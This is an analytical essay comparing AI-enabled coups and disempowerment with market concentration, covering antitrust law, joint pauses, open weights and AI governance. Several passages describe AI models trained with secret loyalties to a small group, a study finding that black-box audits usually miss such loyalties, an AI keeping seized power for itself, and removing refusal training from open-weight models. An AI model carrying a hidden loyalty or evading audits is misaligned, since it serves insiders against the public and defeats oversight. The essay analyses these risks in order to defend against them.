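The best-known account is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. It starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A plotter needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plot. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. In Chile in September 1973, the armed forces did cooperate. Although President Salvador Allende's coalition had won 44% of the vote six months earlier, he could do little to stop them, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts.

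If AI systems did the work of those soldiers and officials, a plotter would have far fewer people to persuade. Suppose each member of a plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. A plot of *n* people then stays secret with probability 0.99^*n*, which is about 90% for ten people and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. These numbers are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence each other, but they show how much the need for many participants protects a country from a coup.

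The simplest route is for a head of state to replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person and obey even illegal orders from that person. Such systems would not refuse an order the way the KGB unit did.

A secret loyalty is harder to stop because few people know it exists. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could train a model that works normally for customers but serves its makers at critical moments. AI systems already help build their successors, so a model with a secret loyalty might build it into later models, eventually including ones that run military equipment.

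The third route is exclusive access. If a small group kept the best models to itself, it could have the equivalent of a huge staff of experts in hacking, weapons design and political strategy while everyone else used older systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of an unreleased model and gradually turn it to their own ends.

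*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models of three sizes to secretly favour someone. Auditors then tried to detect the loyalty without looking at the models' internal workings, at five levels of access and information. They did better when they knew whom a model served, but still usually missed the loyalty. Monitoring the training data worked much better and reliably picked out the planted examples. Insiders could therefore probably hide a loyalty from outside testers, but they would have more trouble hiding it from colleagues who can read the training data. A company has a decent defence if it lets no single team control that data.

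### How a lead could become permanent

A group with better AI might lose its advantage when others catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several ways the group could prevent that, such as buying up scarce minerals and sites for power stations before others see their value, or using temporary influence to shape regulation. The paper also considers two groups on the same growth curve, with one further along.

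The shape of the curve matters a great deal. With ordinary exponential growth, a group that is a year ahead keeps the same proportional lead forever. If growth itself keeps speeding up, the lead widens. One simple curve of this kind sets output at 1 ÷ *R*, where *R* is the number of years until output would, on paper, become infinite. A leader one year ahead then produces more than its follower by a factor of

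*R* ÷ (*R* − 1)

When the follower has ten years left, the leader produces 11% more. At two years it produces twice as much, and at 1.1 years eleven times as much.

No real economy reaches infinity, and the formula assumes that followers can't copy the leader, though the makers of open-weight models have shown that so far they can. A runaway lead would require AI to speed up its own development and the leader to keep its methods and models from everyone else. The first condition looks more plausible than it did in 2025, but the second would be very hard to maintain for years.

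A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* raised another weak point in the coup argument. Someone who relied on AI to seize power would have few people left to control the AI. If the system had goals its makers did not intend, it could keep the power for itself. That could be worse than a dictatorship, though a plotter who understood the risk might well give up.

### Losing influence without a plotter

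People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to take part. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. Each employer that replaces its staff with AI may be making a sensible decision, but if most do so, ordinary people lose much of their bargaining power.

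These changes could reinforce each other. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on taxing its citizens' wages, much as some oil states do now, and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could spend their growing profits lobbying for laws that make it even easier to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen through present trends and incentives, without a sudden leap in AI. They consider the result an existential catastrophe because humanity might permanently lose control of its institutions.

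*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and similar ones for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This seems to be a gap, since people who are losing their jobs can still vote, and American voters have already turned against data centres. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. This is plausible, but their argument would then depend on rivalry between countries, which agreements can reduce.

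Gradual disempowerment, in which most people lose power and can't get it back, doesn't require a small group to acquire that power. Researchers discuss it together with power concentration because the result is similar for most people, and because a population that nobody needs would be easier for someone who seized power to rule.

### Who pays for this research

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, opened a grant programme on power concentration in 2024 and offered up to $4 million. That is more than the highest estimate of what Omidyar spent on critiques of corporate power in AI that year, though the institute's grants could run for three years. In *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, the institute wrote that power can mean a decisive share of the world's resources, control of public attention or a firm grip on political authority.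 It fears tyrannical governments and companies stronger than elected governments, and wrote that in either case "there would be no going back". It also fears AI systems that no human controls.

The programme funded 13 projects. The Future of Life Institute had expected to give most projects between $100,000 and $500,000. Its grant record *OpenMined Foundation* lists $1,661,750 for a system that lets publishers and research institutions keep control of their data and get paid each time an AI system queries it. Two other records, *CalMatters* (2025) and *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), list $350,000 and $315,975 for journalism about who controls AI and how its developers gain influence. *Formation Research* (2025) lists $80,300 for forecasts of how power structures might become fixed for a long time.

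Those four grants total $2.4 million. If the programme stayed within its limit, the other nine shared less than $1.6 million, so OpenMined's grant must be the largest. Its project is also among the closest to the anti-monopoly movement's concerns, since it would give data owners more bargaining power with AI companies. The other projects include a risk index for AI-assisted authoritarianism and research on safeguards that users can't remove from open-weight models. Another, by the Institute for Security and Technology and the Institute for Law & AI, concerns national security in antitrust cases.

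Some of the anti-monopoly movement's work would have had difficulty qualifying for funding from the Future of Life Institute. The institute welcomed proposals for public AI, but warned that it would probably reject projects that dismissed the rapid progress of AI or simply added to existing efforts against concentration. The first criterion would have counted against AI Now's 2025 claim that AI had no profitable uses, and the second against an ordinary campaign to break up Google.

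Longview Philanthropy defined the topic more narrowly. It wanted proposals about AI giving a small group extreme power, not about existing inequalities or technology policy in general. Its typical grant would start at between $100,000 and $2 million a year. Its twelve priority areas include secret loyalties, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and AI that follows the law, but not competition policy.

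Other funders also support this work. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered money and advice to newcomers until February 2026. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* seeks ways for AI systems and people to coordinate without giving all the power to one model, laboratory or government. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* recorded a further $487,000 for reporting on subjects including the relationship between governments and large technology companies.

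### The two ideas compared

AI-enabled power concentration differs from market concentration on every point below.

| | Market concentration | AI-enabled power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds power | A few companies | A person or small group inside a company, army or government |
| Over what | Prices, terms and access in a market | Government, armed force, information and most people's livelihoods |
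| By what route | Large scale, mergers, exclusive contracts, control of inputs | AI that replaces people who could refuse, secret loyalties, exclusive access |
| Can others reverse it? | Usually, through new competitors, courts or new laws, but often slowly | Perhaps not, because the group may control the courts and the army |

Critics of corporate power would add political influence to the first column, which brings the two ideas closer together, though the ideas still differ in degree. A company that gets a bill vetoed has influence, but legislators can pass another bill the next year, as California legislators did with SB 53.

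Whether others can reverse the concentration is the most important difference and the hardest to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone proves neither catastrophe nor permanent loss of power. One must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Longview Philanthropy offers part of an explanation for why they might fail. It says authoritarian governments end when leaders die, foreign powers step in or citizens rebel, but advanced AI could go on pursuing a dead leader's aims and give the regime overwhelming military superiority. If AI became that capable, this would be a good reason to expect the concentration to be permanent, but Longview admits it has no detailed forecast of how events would unfold.

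*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) uses a milder test for companies in the European Union. Under this test, concentrated power is most troubling when people can't understand a decision, negotiate terms, change providers or get a review. Ordinary institutions can make all of these possible, so the test assumes that they still work.

Many people use one phrase for both market dominance and the use of AI to escape the law. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines "power centralization" as AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to inequality. One expert thought the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was fairly conclusive evidence of it. That figure reflects how highly investors value those companies. It doesn't measure their share of any product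 market, and it shows even less about whether anyone could use AI to escape the law.

Safety researchers have no equivalent of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. *PowerBench* covers part of the problem by measuring how far a model will help a user who wants to shift power, and whether that depends on the language of the request, who makes it, or who would be affected. A model that refuses such requests from the public might still obey an insider who can retrain it.

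### Four cases where the ideas come apart

The HHI figures below assume that all developers are the same size.

| Case | HHI | Concentrated market? | Small group with unchecked power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers under strong courts and fair elections | 3,333 | Yes | No |
| Ten developers, one with insiders who control a secretly loyal model | 1,000 | No | Yes, if the plot succeeds |
| Twenty developers that a government commandeers | 500 | No | Yes, if nobody can check the government |
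| A hundred developers whose AI replaces most workers | 100 | No | No, but most people lose influence |

Under strong laws, three AI developers could overcharge their customers for decades without anyone losing the right to vote. The critics would reply that companies that rich would soon weaken those laws. They may be right, but that is a prediction about politics that can't be confirmed from market shares.

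Antitrust law would be almost useless against the insiders. A developer with a tenth of the market is far below the share at which courts usually infer monopoly power, but a secretly loyal model from that developer would still be dangerous if ministries and the army relied on it. Breaking up the company might even leave two companies with copies of that model.

More competitors don't help either if they must all obey one government. A president with emergency powers could order twenty developers to hand over their models as easily as three, perhaps more easily, since small firms have less money to resist. Longview Philanthropy worries that sudden economic or military upheaval could lead countries to nationalise AI. The danger also exists in democracies and with less advanced systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across political regimes and finds that features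 which help authoritarian rule, such as centralised data and gaps in oversight, don't vary consistently with the type of regime.

In the last case, competition makes matters worse. Suppose a task costs $10 when a person does it and $2 when AI does. Competition pushes the price towards $2, so a firm that keeps its staff loses up to $8 on every task. A monopolist charging $15 could keep its staff and still make $5 per task, but it would have little reason to, because it would make $13 by replacing them.

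The two ideas overlap most on exclusive access. If only one company has the best model, its customers can't get an equally good one elsewhere, and outsiders have no comparable model for checking what the company's insiders are doing.

### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic's structure as a public company shows that the two tests can give very different results for the same facts. Its Form S-1 gives a single Class F share to a company of seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei. (The eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not among them, according to Dina (2026), *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.) The share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits. All other voting shareholders together have 49.9%, so the founders could outvote them even if they were unanimous. Omidyar, Ford and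 Nathan Cummings had hoped to be a sympathetic voice among the shareholders, but any votes they still hold can't elect a director against the founders' wishes.

The founders do not control the whole board, however. Zinner explains that the general vote fills three of the seven seats and the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and receive no part of its profits. They choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. One of the trust's five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

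Almost none of this matters for market concentration. The HHI would be the same however many people held Anthropic's votes. The structure does keep Amazon and Google from voting on general matters, which addresses one of the critics' worries, but it does not change their contracts with the company.

Critics who object to private power in itself have a stronger complaint. At most twelve people, none elected by the public, have the final say over one of the leading AI developers. The trust limits the founders' power, but no outsider chooses the trustees. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers who helped design the trust traced it to the founders' belief that AI might soon become immensely powerful. Anyone who shares that belief has reason to want a check from outside the company as well.

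The structure offers real but limited protection against a coup. Four directors whom the founders did not choose could normally outvote the rest of the board and replace a chief executive who was misusing the company's models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also reports that the founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but changes to the company's rules could weaken it.

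Insiders with a secretly loyal model would hide it from the directors, though, and directors can't act on what they don't know. The trustees have no money at stake, which removes one reason to ignore a problem, but they would still need their own technical staff to find such a model. A company with one vote per share would have the same problem, and its scattered shareholders would probably know even less.

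To judge the danger, an outsider would need to know who can change the training data, who can use unreleased models without leaving a record, and whether the trustees can inspect both. The voting rules don't cover any of this. They also wouldn't help much if a government commandeered the company's models, because neither the founders nor the trustees could overrule a lawful order.

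## Where the two agendas agree and where they conflict

Anti-monopoly groups and AI safety groups worry about different kinds of power, but since 2024 they have repeatedly campaigned for the same laws.

### Joint campaigns

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the 2024 bill on the most powerful AI models, first brought the two sides together in California. A California Senate analysis names three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on catastrophic risks; Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation; and Economic Security California Action, an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, which Omidyar Network funds. *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a supporter's account on Astral Codex Ten, credits all three with much of the bill's detail.

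The safety groups wanted safeguards against catastrophe, and the bill would have made developers test their largest models before releasing them. Economic Security California Action (2024) welcomed the testing but also wanted CalCompute, the public computing cluster, for researchers and start-ups without "hundreds of millions to invest". Its director, Teri Olle, described the bill in a California Senate press release as a way to hold large technology companies accountable for their "outsized influence and unchecked power". According to Wiener's California Senate website, the bill would also have required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish clear prices and avoid price discrimination, much as Narechania and Sitaraman recommend.

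After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Encode and Economic Security California Action tried again with SB 53, this time alongside the Secure AI Project, a safety group. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) again praised both the safety rules and CalCompute. SB 53's transparency rules are in force, but CalCompute has no money for computers and the pricing rule was dropped. Omidyar Network endorsed SB 53 among its 2025 bills, but the law has so far done more for safety researchers' aims than for Omidyar's own competition programme.

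Both sides also oppose Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants national rules to override state AI laws. In April 2026 The Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 13 other organisations, some of them AI safety groups, urged Democratic members of Congress to disavow the network's endorsement. Tech Oversight wanted to protect state laws on children, workers and prices, while safety groups wanted to protect laws on frontier models, such as New York's RAISE Act, which Tech Oversight had also supported throughout 2025. Such alliances are easy to form because groups can defend a state's right to pass laws without agreeing on what the laws should require.

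### Whether more developers means more racing

The anti-monopoly movement generally wants more competitors, but many safety researchers fear that this would lead to more racing, in which developers cut safety work because a rival might get ahead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this fear into a simple model:

- Each of *n* teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
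- The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

A small *µ* means that skill matters little compared with skipping precautions. At *µ* = 1, the least skilled team could catch up with the most skilled by dropping every precaution. At *µ* = 5, doing so would close only a fifth of the gap.

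In the simplest version, nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If every team chooses the same *s*, each wins with probability 1 ÷ *n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d* ÷ *µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival. But it also adds *d* to the risk of disaster in the 1 ÷ *n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

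*se* ÷ *µ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *µ* ÷ (*en*)

The risk of disaster is then 1 − *µ* ÷ (*en*), where *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams, or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With *µ* at 1 and enmity at 0.5, two teams take full precautions, three teams run a 33% risk, and five run a 60% risk.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. These figures follow from their formulas, with enmity at 0.5 throughout.

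| What each team knows | 2 teams, *µ* = 1 | 5 teams, *µ* = 1 | 2 teams, *µ* = 5 | 5 teams, *µ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. An antitrust agency would normally do the reverse.

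The one exception in the table is that five teams are safer than two when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Critics of corporate power could also find some support in the formula. When nobody knows anyone's skill, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. With five teams and *µ* at 1, lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 removes the risk, just as merging the five teams into two would. Rules that let a losing developer keep its customers and its access to compute might make losing less frightening, but they would do little to reassure a developer that fears what its rival would do with the technology.

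The model's biggest assumption is that the race ends once, with one winner. This fits the present market badly, because a developer that falls behind can try again with its next release. It would fit better if the leader could get permanently ahead.

The model also leaves out governments, and customers who might punish an unsafe company. If a law forced every team to keep *s* at 0.9 or above, the risk could not exceed 10%, however many teams there were. But more teams would make the law harder to enforce, because regulators would have more companies to inspect.

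The two agendas conflict mainly over measures that would increase the number of companies racing at the frontier. Splitting OpenAI in two would do that, as would giving several newcomers enough compute to catch up with it. Separating Google's cloud business from Gemini would leave the number of frontier developers unchanged, and CalCompute would help academics and start-ups that are nowhere near the frontier.

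### Antitrust law and joint pauses

Antitrust law makes it dangerous for a developer that wants to slow down to ask its rivals to do the same. The problem became urgent on 12 September 2026, when, within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, explain that any of them could slow down alone, but competition made them want a joint effort and some government regulation.

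Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted an American antitrust waiver so that the companies could coordinate. Nine days after the announcements, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI, possibly at the expense of their paying subscribers.

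Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause by AI labs could be illegal per se because the companies would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

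An example shows why courts are so strict. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion from their current models. A new model costs $4 billion to build, and if only one developer builds it, that developer takes $5 billion of sales from the other.

| | The other builds | The other pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **A company that builds earns** | $6 billion | $11 billion |
| **A company that pauses earns** | $5 billion | $10 billion |

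The safety argument for an agreement is that neither company will pause alone, because each does better by building regardless of what the other does. The antitrust objection is that both also gain $4 billion from pausing together, even if the new model is perfectly safe. A judge who sees only the agreement can't tell whether the companies made it for safety or for profit.

Safety might not work as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. That claim, that competition itself was too dangerous, closely resembles the argument for a pause. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people outside the transaction, but few general counsel would want to spend years in court testing that theory.

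The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure, more if the companies sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, and most if they make a formal agreement. But the features that would make companies keep to a pause, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

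European law raises similar problems. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined 14 proposed kinds of cooperation under the EU's ban on anti-competitive agreements. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Hua and Belfield think most of the 14 can be done lawfully if companies are careful. A company may slow its own research, for instance, but not as part of an understanding with a competitor. Warning a rival before a release is risky if the rival can then delay the release.

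Sharing old reports of safety failures carries less legal risk than sharing recent ones, because old reports reveal less about a company's plans. But Hua and Belfield observe that reports are probably worth sharing only if they are recent enough to help others. They suggest publishing the reports, or letting an independent body combine them and remove the names.

There is little evidence that antitrust law already prevents useful safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit, though both companies also had a commercial reason to keep unreleased models from a competitor.

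The anti-monopoly movement bears some responsibility for the uncertainty, however. In December 2024, while Lina Khan still chaired the FTC, the agency and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they considered out of date, and did not replace them. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The two agencies have since asked the public what new guidance should cover, and CEI, a free-market research group, urged them to include AI safety and security.

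The companies want more than guidance and have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in 2026, during negotiations over the annual defence bill.

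The broad request has drawn criticism from people who agree on little else. The Trump administration's phrase for it is "moat-digging", meaning building defences against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but also propose a way to organise safety talks. Hanley also co-wrote Open Markets' 2024 report on AI. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Ferguson questioned whether companies that want both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption are sincere. The two requests are compatible, though, because a company might well want a binding law and ask for permission to coordinate until one exists.

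Most antitrust experts who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One noted that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance how it views a specific plan. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

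Guidance could make joint testing and incident reports legally safer for companies, but a letter from the department would not bind private plaintiffs like the ones who sued in September. For a joint pause, the best answer is a law that orders every developer to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold. Felstead points out that companies obeying a law are not conspiring, and an anti-monopoly group could accept a pause that public officials start and end. He considers such a law the least likely solution in the near term. As a fallback, he suggests a narrow, temporary exemption from Congress that is open to review. This would be much harder to abuse than the broad exemption the companies want.

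### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. This protects customers, but it also applies to a model that turns out to help people make weapons or break into computers. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but users of an open-weight model can remove that training with a little more training, as the Future of Life Institute warns.

Two letters in July 2026 showed that the AI industry was divided. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, called for wider use of open-weight models. Four days later, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to slow development and drew more than 1,300 signatures. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues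 that both proposals would leave the same companies in control. In his view, open weights spread the industry's products through the economy, while managed pacing lets the leading developers help write their own rules.

Open weights are not simply an anti-monopoly cause, because Nvidia and Microsoft make money when people run models, whoever built them. The Future of Life Institute says that technology companies became enormous even though most of their core products had open-source alternatives. Amazon, for example, earns a great deal from renting out machines that run the free operating system Linux. Open weights reduce model developers' power over their customers but may do very little about the power of cloud and chip companies.

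Safety researchers also have reasons to like open weights. A small group can't have exclusive access to a model that anyone can download, and outsiders can study its internal workings for signs of a secret loyalty. These benefits are limited while the best closed models stay some months ahead, because a plotter would use one of those instead.

The danger of wide release depends on what a model can do. If it finds flaws in software, defenders can use it too and may repair many of the flaws within days. If it helps someone design a disease, a vaccine could take months, so release would favour the attacker. A sensible rule would therefore allow release unless tests found a specific dangerous ability that defenders could not match. When defenders only need time, a delay of a few months might be enough, though it would also spare closed developers a competitor for that period.

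Safeguards that users can't remove, the subject of one Future of Life Institute grant, would make the choice easier. SB 1047 would also have created a council to promote safe open-source AI. Even perfect safeguards wouldn't settle who decides which abilities are too dangerous to release.

### Safety rules that protect incumbents

Companies sometimes welcome regulation because their competitors can't afford it. If a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20%.

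The usual solution is to exempt small companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The same $20 million would be at most 4% of that revenue. The exemption doesn't work for every danger, though, because a small company could also train a model that helps people make weapons.

Licensing would be a bigger barrier, since a developer would need a regulator's permission to train or release a model. The regulator would probably have to borrow experts from the companies it licenses, and those experts might honestly believe that only their employers' methods are safe. Security rules can exclude a whole way of doing business. For example, a law requiring every frontier developer to keep its weights secret would ban open-weight models at the frontier, whatever the law's purpose.

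The history of SB 53 suggests that weak rules are at least as likely as rules that shut out newcomers. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic, which supported the bill, earned $1 million about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A penalty that small will keep few newcomers out of the industry and will not deter Anthropic from breaking the law.

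Critics say safety rules are both too weak to matter and strong enough to keep competitors out. One rule can hardly be both, though large companies may favor a weak rule that blocks a stronger one. Another SB 53 amendment stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models, which gives developers one set of state rules instead of many local ones.

The industry's opposition to SB 1047 also counts against the idea that safety rules mainly protect incumbents from competition, although many technology companies supported the bill, according to the Senate analysis. One could test whether a company wants protection from competitors by checking whether it also supports measures that reduce its advantage, such as auditors it doesn't choose or free government testing for small developers.

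### One Western project or several

Safety researchers disagree among themselves about how far to centralise AI development. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest merging teams, which at the extreme could mean a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence, perhaps with government backing. That project would have no Western rival to race against, so its staff could spend longer on safety.

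OpenAI's charter contains a milder version, known as the Assist Clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. Hua and Belfield list ways to keep such a promise, including selling the company to the leader, transferring staff and lending compute. Antitrust officials would find nearly all of them alarming. The charter doesn't define which projects would qualify, so OpenAI might never have to do any of this.

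In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, tentatively concluded that centralising Western AGI development would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. They found its effects on racing and on security against theft much harder to judge. For instance, a single project might be easier to guard, but spies would have more reason to attack it, and China might race harder against it.

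To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose each project has an independent 5% chance that insiders secretly gain control of its models.

| | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders control at least one | 5% | 23% |
| Insiders control most of them | 5% | 0.1% |

A single well-guarded AI project would be safer than five if one corrupted project could seize a country before anyone reacted. But if the other projects could notice and resist, five would be much safer. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and it probably depends on how far ahead the leading project is.

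The anti-monopoly movement would presumably side with Forethought against a single project, since it would be a complete monopoly. Five projects that all obeyed one government would satisfy neither group. Two or three projects with separate owners and no secret agreement between them might satisfy Forethought but still look like an oligopoly to Open Markets.

### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures don't require a choice between more developers and fewer, and independent audits are probably the easiest of these to agree on. Hua and Belfield recommend them because an outside auditor can check two rivals without revealing either one's secrets to the other. To detect a secret loyalty, auditors would need to see the training data. Audits do little about market power, because a company can pass every safety test and still overcharge its customers. They would help more if auditors also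 checked whether cloud companies serve their own models first when chips are scarce.

Whistleblower protection helps mainly against plots, which depend on secrecy. Removing contractors from SB 53's protections weakened them, because people who prepare training data on contract could be the first to notice something odd. Whistleblower protection does little against corporate dominance, because much of what the critics object to, such as Amazon's share of the cloud market, is legal and already public.

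Disclosure of internal use is harder to get right. An insider who wants to misuse a model will probably do it before release, when only the developer knows what the model can do. SB 53 requires developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. An earlier version would have made the risk assessments public, but an amendment kept the summaries confidential. The racing model offers some support for confidentiality, because in the table's case of five teams where skill matters a lot, the risk of disaster rises from 1% to 22% when every team learns how skilled the others are.

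But a confidential report doesn't help business customers who want to know whether a developer keeps its best model for its own products. It is also a poor defence against a government that itself wants to misuse the model. Developers could publish their rules for who may use unreleased models, and how often staff broke them, without revealing what the models can do.

Limits on insider control do the most to reduce the danger that safety researchers fear. A company could require two teams to approve changes to training data, keep permanent records of who uses its unreleased models, and let independent directors inspect both. People who object to private power in itself would gain modestly, because a chief executive would have less freedom to act alone. A small business that depends on the company would gain almost nothing, because a company with these controls could still cut off a customer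 at short notice.

By contrast, equal access to cloud computing would help that small business a great deal but wouldn't stop insiders from training a secretly loyal model. Public compute comes closer to serving both aims. Start-ups could use it to build products, and academics could use it to look for hidden loyalties in open-weight models. Academics could check closed models only if the developers gave them access.
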